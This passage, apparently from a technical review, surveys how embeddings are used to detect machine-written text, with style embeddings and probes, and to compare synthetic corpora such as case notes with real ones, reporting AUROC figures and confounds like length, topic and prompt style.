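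$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d' \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Take a collection on which the best probe would score 0.95. A probe with a cosine of 0.8 to it scores 0.91, one with a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.79, and one with a cosine of −0.2 scores 0.37, which is worse than guessing. "Moderate" similarity between benchmarks is therefore compatible with useful transfer and also with a large loss.

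The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Quaremba and colleagues | Laubrock |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sixteen subsets of 2,000 texts each | 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments, 238 textbook summaries |
| Generators | Mixed, including GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and Cohere models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.3 |
| Split within a collection | Random | Grouped by human original |
| Transfer test | Between subsets of one benchmark | Between newspaper text and chats |
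| AUROC after transfer | 0.81 to 0.99 | About 0.37 from news to chats, 0.60 to 0.73 from chats to news |

The grouped split probably does not explain the disagreement. It affects scores within a collection, and Laubrock's scores within collections were high even with grouping. His cutting the chats to 25 words is also an unlikely cause, since short texts should push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than below it.

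The difference between the training and test data is a more likely explanation. Newspaper articles differ more from private messages between friends than two Wikipedia tasks differ from each other. Laubrock's prompts also discouraged the usual signs of machine writing. They told the models to write a spontaneous message for a group chat, and two of the three versions included other messages by the same student to imitate. He then had one version revised using students' comments on what still sounded like AI.

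The newspaper corpus has only 14 original articles, so the news direction could be a quirk of those articles. A separate experiment makes this less likely. Laubrock fine-tuned a language model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a news text was human or machine. The news texts came from an Austrian newspaper and two other generators. Adding these judgements improved the model's answers on the newspaper and textbook corpora but reversed them on the chats. The training on news therefore carried over to other generators and to another kind of formal prose, but not to informal messages.

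However, Laubrock's results suggest that some common signal exists. The probes trained on chats ranked newspaper texts better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.73. At least one direction in the embedding space therefore separates human from AI text in both corpora, if only weakly. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which gives the same sign for transfer from chats to newspapers as for the reverse. The signs can differ if the embeddings are scattered differently in the two corpora, because logistic regression gives less weight to noisy features.

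An invented example with two features reproduces the pattern. The first feature is a true sign of machine authorship. Machine texts score 1 higher on it than human texts in both corpora, and its standard deviation is 1. The second feature is formality. Machine texts score 1 higher on it in the news, where its standard deviation is 0.5, and 1 lower in the chats, where its standard deviation is 2. The best linear probe weights each feature by the difference between machine and human scores divided by the variance, which gives weights of (1, 4) for the news and (1, −0.25) for the chats.

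| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, both features | AUROC, formality removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| News | Chats | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Chats | Chats | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Chats | News | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The news probe relies mostly on formality, the more reliable cue in the news, so it fails on the chats. The chat probe mostly ignores formality and transfers. A direction that works on both corpora exists here, but a probe trained on only one may not find it. The two papers could both be right for the same reason. Similar training and test texts would share cues like formality as well as any true sign of authorship, while Laubrock's change of text type reversed some of those cues.

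It is still unknown whether real hidden states contain a strong general feature. In Laubrock's chats, machine messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than human ones, while most post-trained models, when asked directly, treated nouns, adjectives and long words as signs of AI. That fits the example, but it doesn't show what difference between human and machine text remains once such cues are removed. Ordinary word frequencies also separated each of his corpora at least as well as the probes did. Quaremba and colleagues write that their own results do not establish a universal direction, because hidden states contain many potential confounds.

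### Removing the parts that do not transfer

Wei (2024), in *Team AT at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, an entry to the 2024 SemEval competition, tested whole embeddings, including GloVe word vectors, Sentence-BERT and other simple ones, against a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, used data from the same competition but removed parts of the embedding, much as the last column of the example deletes the misleading feature.

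A logistic regression trained on averaged RoBERTa token vectors separated human from machine text almost perfectly within a domain. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human and on machine texts, was 82.8% on unseen generators and 73.0% on unseen domains. Results depended heavily on the training and test domains. Training on Reddit answers and testing on peer reviews gave 91%, while training on scientific abstracts and testing on WikiHow guides gave 54%.

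Kuznetsov and colleagues tried three kinds of removal. The simplest switches off all the attention heads in one layer of the encoder. A second deletes individual coordinates of the embedding. To choose them, a search trains the classifier on one domain without a given coordinate, tests it on another domain, and then swaps the two domains.

The third erases a linguistic concept, such as sentence structure. The researchers take sentences with known structures and find the part of the embedding that predicts the structure. For an embedding $z$, the cleaned version is

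$$\hat z = z - P z,$$

where $P$ extracts the part that carries the concept. The method they used, LEACE, chooses the smallest change that gives all the classes the same average embedding. After that, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

On the competition data, switching off the first layer's attention heads raised accuracy on unseen domains from 73.0% to 76.0%. The change for individual pairs of domains ranged from −7.1 to +18.9 points. Erasing information about the top-level structure of sentences gave 75.1%, with the largest gains when the training texts came from Wikipedia or scientific abstracts. Erasing information about which words a text contains raised accuracy for some pairs and lowered it for others. Erasing the ability to spot scrambled or ill-fitting words lowered accuracy on unseen generators, so that ability seems to help classifiers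 transfer to new generators.

The paper's largest gains come from a second data set, with three domains and two generators (GPT-4o and an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family). Removing selected heads from RoBERTa raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 70.1% to 79.2%. Removing selected coordinates from BERT raised it from 71.1% to 85.2%.

Those gains are partly due to how the heads and coordinates were selected. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the heads using samples from every generator and domain in that data set, and the coordinates using two of its three domains. When they used the same RoBERTa heads and coordinates on the competition data, accuracy on unseen domains rose by only 1.3 points with the selected heads and 1.5 with the selected coordinates. Accuracy on unseen generators fell by 2.8 points with the heads and 0.2 with the coordinates.

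Removing the top PCA directions, a common way to discard unwanted variation, made no significant difference. None of the methods helped much with Phi-2, a larger model that generates text. But Phi-2's unmodified embeddings already reached 86.7% on unseen combinations, slightly more than BERT's did after the best removal, so using a stronger encoder may work as well as careful removal.

Some of the hardest transfers stayed below 50% even after removal, so the classifier was systematically wrong on them, as Laubrock's news probe was on the chats. The texts were in English, and several of the worst failures involved GPT-4o. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that a hidden watermark in GPT-4o's output may explain these failures, but they do not test for one. Scores would also fall below chance if ordinary stylistic cues were reversed.

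### Steering vectors as a detector

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's hidden states that researchers can add during processing to change the model's output. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, use such directions only to measure text. They average the hidden states of all tokens at each layer of a frozen model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, and find a direction $v_l$ of length 1 that separates human from machine training texts. A new text with average hidden state $a_l$ gets the score

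$$s_l = \frac{a_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert a_l \rVert}$$

at layer $l$. A logistic regression then combines the scores from all the layers, so the detector learns which layers to trust, whereas Quaremba and colleagues' layer-averaged probe counts every layer equally.

On DetectRL, the AUROC was at least 0.998 when the training and test texts came from the same source. Across domains, detectors generally scored higher when the training and test texts were similarly formal. Scores were 0.97 to 0.98 between scientific abstracts and news articles, and 0.99 between stories and reviews, whichever domain was used for training. Detectors trained on a domain from one pair and tested on a domain from the other scored 0.82 to 0.95. Replacing GPT-Neo with Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised the lowest score for any pair of domains to 0.94, so part of the drop in score came from the model used to process the texts.

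Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also looked at which words each direction favours in the model's vocabulary. In all four language models they tested, the machine side included "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing". The human side favoured casual words such as "anyway" and "basically". A person who writes formally, or a model told to write a casual message, would tend to score on the wrong side of that feature.

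Word choice and formatting explain only part of the detector's success. A classifier that used counts of such features had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL and 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten text. The full detector scored 9 to 24 points higher.

Transfer depended more on how the direction was found than on the choice of final classifier. Directions from logistic regression transferred best. Directions from the average human text to the average machine text scored close to chance on the hardest pairs of domains, as did PCA directions computed from the differences between human and machine texts. A difference between averages includes every difference between the two sets, however noisy, while logistic regression gives noisy differences less weight. Quaremba and colleagues support their shared direction partly with a plot in which lines between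 the human and machine averages run roughly parallel across DetectRL's domains. Because directions of this kind can transfer poorly, the plot is weaker evidence of transfer than the probes' scores.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also ran a cross-benchmark test, which the probe study lacks. They trained their detector on 500 pairs from MIRAGE, each a human text and a text polished by GPT-3.5, and tested it without adjustment on DetectRL and on PADBen, a collection of paraphrased machine text. It had the highest average AUROC of the detectors compared on both benchmarks. When they trained it on DetectRL instead and tested it on MIRAGE and PADBen, it beat the detectors that need no training, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large did slightly better. The signal therefore carries over to benchmarks with different prompts and cleaning, though hidden states have no clear advantage over fine-tuning in this test.

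Performance was much lower on RAID at a strict threshold. A version trained on DetectRL, with four directions per layer, caught 56% of RAID's machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 5%. It caught 79% of the texts from chat-tuned models but far fewer from base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions and whose output wasn't in the classifier's training data.

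## Embeddings trained to capture writing style

Kuznetsov and colleagues removed unwanted information from embeddings after training. Other researchers try to keep topic out from the start by training an encoder on human writing labelled by author. A person's punctuation, phrasing and sentence structure tend to stay similar across subjects, so an encoder that learns to recognise authors should learn those habits. It might then be able to distinguish a language model's writing as it would another author's.

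### Contrastive training on authors

This is contrastive training with texts by the same author as the matching pairs and texts by different authors as the pairs to push apart. Each training step uses a batch that contains at least two texts by each of many authors. A common loss function is InfoNCE:

$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ are the embeddings of two texts by the same author. The sum covers $z_i^+$ and the embeddings of texts by other authors in the batch. The fraction works like the probability of picking the text by the same author, and the loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar texts dominate the sum.

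Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the same-author text has a cosine similarity of 0.6, and two texts by other people have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. The three terms are $e^6 \approx 403$, $e^5 \approx 148$ and $e^2 \approx 7$, so the fraction is 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If training moves the similarities to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.05. At the start, the text with similarity 0.5 adds 20 times as much to the sum as the text with similarity 0.2, so training mainly pushes away the most similar text by someone else.

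The labels determine what the encoder learns. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, used this loss with the labels "human" and "machine" instead of author names, and called the results style embeddings. Nothing in that training discourages the encoder from using topic or formatting. Their detector, trained on the RAID benchmark, was 96% accurate on RAID and 98% accurate on CHEAT, a collection of academic abstracts, a type of text also found in RAID. On M4, which includes Reddit answers and how-to guides, it was 51% accurate and caught only 4% of the machine texts.

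### How topic leaks in, and the hard-pair remedy

Training on author labels doesn't by itself stop an encoder from learning topic instead of style. Suppose one person in a batch writes only about fishing and everyone else writes about other things. An encoder that represents only topic might give the two fishing texts a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with each of the other texts. With the same temperature and two other texts, the loss is 0.0007, so training would barely change the encoder, even though the encoder has learned nothing about style.

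Training on pairs of texts that one person wrote at different times can partly separate style from topic. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to train a version of the style embedding LUAR on comments by five million Reddit users. But some people write about the same topic for years, so their paired texts can still share a topic. According to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which studied the same family of embeddings, completely separating style from topic "may be beyond reach".

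Hard pairs address the problem more directly. A hard positive is two texts by one author on different topics, and a hard negative is two texts by different authors on the same topic. In the fishing example, the positive could be the angler's post about taxes, and one of the negatives could be a fishing post by someone else. The topic-only encoder now gives the tax post a similarity of 0.1 and the other person's fishing post 0.9. Its loss is 8.0, which is worse than the 1.1 it would get by treating all three texts as equally similar.

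*Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) compares ways to control for content in the training pairs. Using conversation labels separated style from content better than using broader domain labels or no control. Later studies call the resulting embedding CISR.

STEB, the benchmark for style embeddings, shows the difference that hard pairs make. In one group of tests, an encoder must indicate whether the same person wrote two passages. The passages overlap more in topic at each level of difficulty, so topic becomes less useful as a clue. Rivera Soto and colleagues report these AUROCs:

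| Embedding | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina Embeddings v3 | Meaning | 0.888 | 0.689 | 0.448 |
| LUAR-CRUD | Author pairs | 0.866 | 0.759 | 0.612 |
| CISR | Hard author pairs | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.656 |

The meaning encoder does best on the easy pairs but worse than guessing on the hard ones. CISR is the weakest of the three on the easy pairs and the strongest on the hard ones. Since LUAR beats CISR only on the easy pairs, it seems to get part of its score from topic.

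Even CISR embeddings still capture a lot of content. In a harsher test, an encoder compares a sentence with two candidates, one in the same style with different content and the other a paraphrase in a different style. An encoder that favored neither style nor content would place the same-style candidate closer half of the time. Rivera Soto and colleagues, in their work on paraphrase inversion, found that LUAR did so in 5% of cases and CISR in 24%. The test is extreme because a paraphrase shares nearly all of its content with the original, but content still outweighed style in both embeddings.

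### Detection from a handful of examples

In the 2024 study, Rivera Soto and colleagues treated each language model as an author. They combined five or ten short texts from one model, each at most 128 tokens long, into a single embedding. They then scored new groups of the same size by their cosine similarity to that embedding. The main version of LUAR had not been trained on machine text.

The researchers measured the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5. On Amazon reviews and four M4 domains, LUAR scored 0.87 with groups of five texts and 0.96 with groups of ten, while CISR scored 0.84 and 0.93. Sentence-BERT, which represents meaning, scored 0.62 and 0.72 with the same examples, so topic is unlikely to explain LUAR's result.

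The prompt could still explain some of this result, because the examples and the test texts came from the same generator and domain, often with similar instructions. The researchers did vary some prompts. For the Amazon reviews, they told each model to imitate the author of a real review, and for Reddit they assigned personas such as a teenager or a "skeptical optimist". Despite these varied prompts, the style embedding separated human and machine texts much better than Sentence-BERT did on a UMAP plot of Reddit texts.

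A separate experiment gives less support for a general machine style. The team trained a classifier on frozen LUAR embeddings of political posts by people and by older models (GPT-2 and OPT). It scored 0.86 on familiar data but 0.54 on posts by newer models, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 0.97 to 0.54. Fresh examples from the target model therefore seem to matter a great deal for detection.

Having more texts also helps. In the later paraphrase-inversion tests, LUAR scored 0.60 with one example and 0.87 with five, so a teacher with one suspicious essay is in a much weaker position than a moderator with ten posts from one account.

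### Learning style by undoing a paraphrase

Rivera Soto and colleagues had Mistral-7B paraphrase human Reddit posts. Paraphrasing changes wording and punctuation but is meant to keep the meaning. They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to reconstruct each original post from its paraphrase. This task, called paraphrase inversion, needs no author labels.

The model also receives two embeddings of the original, one from a frozen encoder of meaning and one from the style encoder, which trains along with the model. Because the paraphrase and the frozen embedding already supply most of the meaning, the style encoder can reduce the reconstruction error mainly by supplying what the paraphrase changed, such as punctuation, sentence structure and word choice. The researchers call the result LUSR.

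LUSR scored 0.96 with five examples on the same few-shot task as in 2024, compared with 0.89 for the best version of LUAR. Training the meaning encoder as well lowered the score to 0.91, which supports the idea that freezing it keeps content out of the style embedding. The scores for LUAR and Sentence-BERT match those from 2024, when each test item was a group of five texts, so the 0.96 is probably for groups of five too.

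LUSR may have an advantage in detection because every training example pairs a human text with a machine rewording of it, which is close to the difference a detector needs to find. But it must have learned more than this. Although it was trained without author labels, it had an AUROC of 0.74 at telling whether two texts had the same author, close to LUAR's 0.78. In the harsher test of style against content, it placed the same-style sentence closer in 25% of cases, about as often as CISR.

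The team also built a detector that needs no sample text from the target model. Following Zeng and colleagues, they fine-tuned LUSR to gather machine texts around a centre and push human texts away. On the MAGE benchmark, its AUROC on unseen generators was 0.97, compared with 0.93 for Longformer, a fine-tuned classifier. On unseen domains, Longformer did better, at 0.95 against 0.91. An embedding that excludes topic should have its biggest advantage on new domains, but fine-tuning on labels may have let domain cues back in, or style may vary between domains.

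### Whether style survives disguise

Several tools can alter machine text to help it evade detectors. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested whether these changes remove a model's style. They gave two detectors the same 100 ordinary texts by each model, then tested them on altered texts. One detector used an embedding of style and the other an embedding of meaning.

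The style detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on disguised text, close to its 0.97 to 0.98 on undisguised text. Its lowest score against any disguise was 0.87. On disguised text, the meaning-based detector averaged 0.73, and two word-probability detectors, which were given no examples, averaged 0.66 and 0.70. Rivera Soto and colleagues matched the length of human and machine texts before applying the disguises, so differences in length are unlikely to explain these results.

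They also built a stronger disguise that defeated every detector, including the style detector, when only one document was available. As they added documents from the same source, human and machine text became distinguishable again.

### A linear classifier on 81 authors

*Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) used more recent models. Its data came from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), in which 81 people wrote letters, speeches, apologies and similar personal texts. Each person wrote two texts without help and edited four drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini to sound more like themselves. Maier and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 write new versions of those four texts, using each person's notes and one sample of their writing.

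They embedded every text with a frozen LUAR model, which gives 512 numbers per text. For each source of machine text, they trained a linear support vector machine to separate its 324 texts from the 162 that people wrote unaided. They kept each person's texts on the same side of the data split. They included both human texts from each author to train the classifier on a wider range of human writing.

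| Machine text | AUROC, 512 dimensions | AUROC, PCA to 32 dimensions | AUROC, text length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini drafts | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.818 |
| o4-mini drafts edited by people | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.880 |

A classifier with 513 parameters and only about 390 training texts can fit accidental patterns. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with PCA left 33 parameters, and the scores barely dropped. With shuffled labels, the scores were 0.47 to 0.49, so the procedure itself doesn't produce a separation. On a t-SNE map, the Opus texts overlapped the human ones, another case where a map didn't show a difference that a linear classifier could find.

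Length is the main confound. Because length alone scores 0.880 for GPT-5.5, Maier and colleagues conclude that detecting GPT-5.5 depends mostly on length, while detecting Opus depends on style. Judging by their cross-model test, however, GPT-5.5's texts probably differ from human ones in style as well as length. A classifier trained on Opus texts scored 0.913 on GPT-5.5's, and one trained on GPT-5.5's texts scored 0.888 on Opus's. Length is nearly useless for detecting Opus, so a classifier that had learned mainly length from GPT-5.5 would have scored close to 0.5 on Opus.

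Maier and colleagues interpret the transfer as a general signature of leading models. But both models received the same kind of prompt, asking for 100 to 200 words, so part of the signature could come from the prompt. Both classifiers also used the same 162 human texts, and the researchers describe the grouped split for the main scores but not for the cross-model ones. If they did not hold people out for the cross-model scores, the classifiers could have scored higher by recognising human texts from training.

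### Style and general-purpose encoders on machine text

STEB compares 40 ways of representing text, mostly without training a classifier on top. For machine text, the k-means algorithm usually sorts the embeddings into groups without using the labels. A score from 0 to 100 then measures how well the groups match the true sources. In the standard tests, the sources are people and each generator, up to 28 in one collection. In the tests on machine text altered to evade detection, the only labels are human and machine, so scores in the two columns below are not comparable with each other.

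| Encoder | Type | Standard texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | General-purpose | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| StyleDistance | Style | 30.1 | 70.1 |
| LUAR-MUD | Style | 28.2 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | General-purpose | 23.1 | 35.3 |
| STAR | Style | 22.8 | 100.0 |
| CISR | Style | 22.8 | 64.3 |
| MSR | Style | 17.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Meaning | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Meaning | 6.3 | 0.0 |

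The encoders trained for meaning are at the bottom of both columns. Style embeddings mostly do much better, but none beats DeBERTa on either kind of text. MSR, a style embedding trained on authors in many languages, scores close to zero on altered text, so author training alone does not guarantee a good result.

K-means separates texts by their largest differences, which in a meaning encoder are probably differences in topic. So a score near 0 doesn't rule out a smaller authorship signal, like the one Vargas and colleagues found in scientific abstracts.

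The two perfect scores also call for some caution, because all three collections of altered text come from DetectRL. An artefact in that benchmark may explain these scores as well as the perfect AUROC of Quaremba and colleagues' probe. Alternatively, the alterations may make machine text more distinctive.

### Does the embedding record the style a prompt requested?

An encoder that ignores topic could still respond to the instructions used to generate a text. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) shows that style embeddings respond to these instructions. Kim and Jurgens wrote prompts from a list of 1,010 style features, such as "use short, punchy words" or "use kindergarten-level language", and had three open models answer 300,000 real questions in the requested styles. The style encoder was trained on texts labelled by author.

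On a t-SNE map of these embeddings, texts written to different style prompts formed separate clusters. The models' default style lay near "use professional language only", and human answers lay near "use short, punchy words". Distances between t-SNE clusters are unreliable, but Kim and Jurgens got stronger evidence by training a decoder to write out the style prompt from the embedding alone. It matched the wording of the original prompts considerably better than language models that read the full text. Their data contain about four answers per prompt and they describe no split by prompt, so many of the test prompts may also have appeared in training. Even so, the embeddings clearly carried information about the instructions.

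Removing topic from an embedding does not remove the prompt confound, because texts generated from the same instruction share the style it requests. Text that a person writes in a professional tone could also have an embedding close to those of a model's default output.

Other studies suggest that a model's own style persists under at least some instructions. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, using either a simple prompt or a detailed one that explained which features of style to copy. In maps of LUAR embeddings, most models' imitations lay apart from the reviewers' own texts, and the imitations from the two prompts overlapped. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations came closest, but they copied many of the reviewers' sentences and phrases. Baumler and colleagues likewise found that o4-mini's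 drafts for one person were no more alike in style than its drafts for different people, even though each prompt included the person's notes.

Giving a model a sample of a person's writing as well as notes can bring its text closer to that person's style. In the data from 81 authors, the average similarity between a machine text and the person's own writing was 0.50 for o4-mini, which had only notes, and about 0.65 for GPT-5.5 and Opus, which also had a sample. Two texts by the same person averaged 0.70. Some of the gain could come from the newer models rather than the sample. A classifier still detected the GPT-5.5 and Opus texts with an AUROC above 0.93.

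These findings are compatible if a style embedding captures both a model's habits and the style the prompt requested. Kim and Jurgens used sharply different instructions, while both of Gupta and Ishihara's prompts requested the same thing. Researchers could measure how much the model's habits and the requested style each contribute by repeating Xia and colleagues' test across prompt styles, using linear probes on style embeddings and new human authors in the test set.

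## Comparing a whole synthetic corpus with a real one

Some researchers generate documents to stand in for real ones that they can't share, such as medical or social-work records. They already know who wrote each text, but they need to find out how closely the synthetic collection as a whole resembles the real one. Embeddings are a common way to measure this.

### Measuring the gap between two collections

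A two-sample test checks whether two collections could be random samples from the same source. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) does this with an ordinary classifier. The researcher labels the texts in one collection 0 and those in the other 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the remaining $n$. If both collections come from the same source, the labels are arbitrary and the classifier can only guess. The number of correct answers then behaves like the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses, so the accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

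An accuracy of 55% on 100 held-out texts is one standard deviation above guessing and could easily be luck. On 10,000 texts it is ten standard deviations above. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 0.5, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. For a true accuracy of 55% and $\alpha = 0.05$, the power is 26% with 100 held-out texts and 94% with 1,000.

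A positive result means only that the collections differ in some way. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine learning papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning. Their test detected the difference in practically every trial, although people wrote both sets. The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the held-out texts are independent, which is false if many of them share a prompt or an author.

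Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no classifier. It compares how similar texts are within each collection with how similar they are across the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are embeddings of two random real texts, $y$ and $y'$ are embeddings of two random synthetic texts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs. The similarity $k$ is often a Gaussian, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If the collections come from the same source, the three averages are equal and MMD is 0.

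Suppose each embedding is a single number, the real texts lie at 0 and 1, the synthetic texts lie at 2 and 3, and $2\sigma^2 = 1$. The two real texts have a similarity of $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, and so do the two synthetic ones. The four pairs that cross between the collections have an average similarity of 0.101. So

$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx 0.368 + 0.368 - 2(0.101) \approx 0.53.$$

Moving the synthetic texts to 10 and 11 raises the result to 0.74, and moving them to 100 and 101 leaves it at 0.74. MMD stops growing once the collections are several $\sigma$ apart, so its value depends on $\sigma$. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the usual choice of $\sigma$, the median distance between all pairs of texts.

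*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives another definition of MMD. Each function in a restricted family has an average over each collection, and MMD is the largest gap between the two averages for any of these functions. The classifier test is similar because it also searches for a function that separates the collections. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the units of such measures are hard to interpret. An MMD of 0.02 means little by itself, and it can be compared fairly only with values that use the same encoder and the same $\sigma$.

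A single distance also can't show whether synthetic texts are unrealistic or merely too narrow. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) measures these two faults separately for generated images. It draws a sphere around each real embedding, reaching to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic embeddings that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real embeddings that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the synthetic embeddings.

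For example, let $k$ be 1, and suppose that two real notes about housing lie at 0 and 1 and two about jobs at 5 and 6. Four synthetic notes lie at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Every real sphere has a radius of 1, and each synthetic note falls inside at least one of them, so precision is 1. The synthetic spheres have radii of 0.2 or 0.3. They contain the real notes at 0 and 1 but not those at 5 and 6, so recall is 0.5. The synthetic notes are all plausible, but none is about jobs.

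A synthetic text far from the others gets a huge sphere, which can inflate recall. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) therefore proposes coverage, the share of real texts whose own sphere contains at least one synthetic text.

### Synthetic case notes

*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (Lin, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) applies all of these measures to notes that case managers write after each contact with a client. The real notes come from a US agency that helps people with housing. The agency can't publish them, because a sequence of events can identify a client even without a name.

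To make a shareable version of the real notes, the researchers had a language model on their own computers extract facts from each one, such as housing status and services provided. They estimated how often each fact occurs and how it changes from one note to the next, then sampled histories for invented clients from these estimates. GPT-5.2 wrote each synthetic note from the invented facts, the client's earlier notes, a style setting and a few real notes with personal details removed. The researchers compared the resulting 3,137 synthetic notes about 87 invented clients with 62,901 real notes about 1,681 clients.

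They embedded the notes with two sentence encoders, BGE-Large and MPNet. For each encoder, they trained logistic regression to separate the synthetic notes from equally many real ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.966 with BGE-Large and 0.938 with MPNet. They then tried to find out what the classifier was using:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| BGE-Large embeddings | 0.966 |
| BGE-Large embeddings, real notes matched in length | 0.965 |
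| MPNet embeddings | 0.938 |
| MPNet embeddings, real notes matched in length | 0.939 |
| 16 surface features | 0.822 |
| Word count alone | 0.554 |

Length explains almost none of the separation between synthetic and real notes. Word count alone is barely better than guessing, and choosing real notes with the same spread of lengths as the synthetic ones left the scores unchanged. Surface style explains much of the separation. The 16 features used to measure it include punctuation rates, words in capitals and variation in sentence length, and none of them measures what a note says.

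The rest of the gap could come from content or from aspects of style that the 16 features miss, and these controls don't separate the two. Other results suggest that content contributes. The extracted facts included a time reference for 61% of the real notes but 1.7% of the synthetic ones, and a contact with someone other than the client for 42% versus 7%. About 9% of the real notes are email threads, which the pipeline never produces.

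In another test, Lin and colleagues described each client with more than one note by 33 numbers, computed from the structured facts and the timing of the notes. A classifier separated the 54 synthetic clients from 54 real ones with an AUROC of 0.929. GPT-5.2 wrote none of this data, so the separation came from how the researchers sampled the invented histories. For clients with a single note, the AUROC was only 0.573.

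The score for notes may also be somewhat too high if the split was not grouped by client, because the pipeline gives each client one writing style and the longest history has 363 notes.

### What real notes score against each other

Even two samples of real notes don't have perfect precision and recall. To find a realistic ceiling, Lin and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of 2,000 real notes and compared them with each other:

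| Encoder | Comparison | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | Synthetic and real | 0.690 | 0.144 | 0.566 |
| BGE-Large | Real and real | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.971 |
| MPNet | Synthetic and real | 0.829 | 0.223 | 0.604 |
| MPNet | Real and real | 0.847 | 0.843 | 0.972 |

The synthetic notes reach 86% of this ceiling for precision with BGE-Large and 98% with MPNet, but only 18% and 26% for recall. Most synthetic notes lie where real notes lie, but together they miss much of the variety in the real collection.

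A classifier separates the two collections almost perfectly even though 69% of the synthetic notes fall inside real spheres. As in the earlier t-SNE example, a small, consistent shift hardly changes the distances but is enough for a classifier to tell the collections apart.

The ceiling applies only to precision, recall and coverage, and Lin and colleagues ran no matching control for the AUROC. A classifier trained to separate two random halves of the real notes would score about 0.5, which would not be very informative. It would be more useful to train the classifier to separate real notes by different caseworkers or from different years, because real collections can also be easy to tell apart.

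Eight social workers had more trouble than the classifiers telling synthetic notes from real ones. Each judged the same three notes, two synthetic and one real, and together they got 15 of the 24 judgments right. Seven of the eight mistook a clipped, 73-word synthetic note for a real one. Several expected AI text to be more polished and wordier than a caseworker's, which doesn't help identify a note like this. With only three notes and eight people, the result is a rough indication.

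### How the production method changes the distance

Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to write 162 notes directly, each from a one-line scenario, with no invented history or example notes. Using BGE-Large embeddings, the squared MMD to the same real notes was 0.172 for the direct notes and 0.024 for the pipeline's notes.

The number of notes doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers drew 40 random sets of 162 notes from the pipeline's output, the average was still 0.024. The same model generated the notes in both cases, so most of the distance between the direct notes and the real ones came from how the researchers used it.

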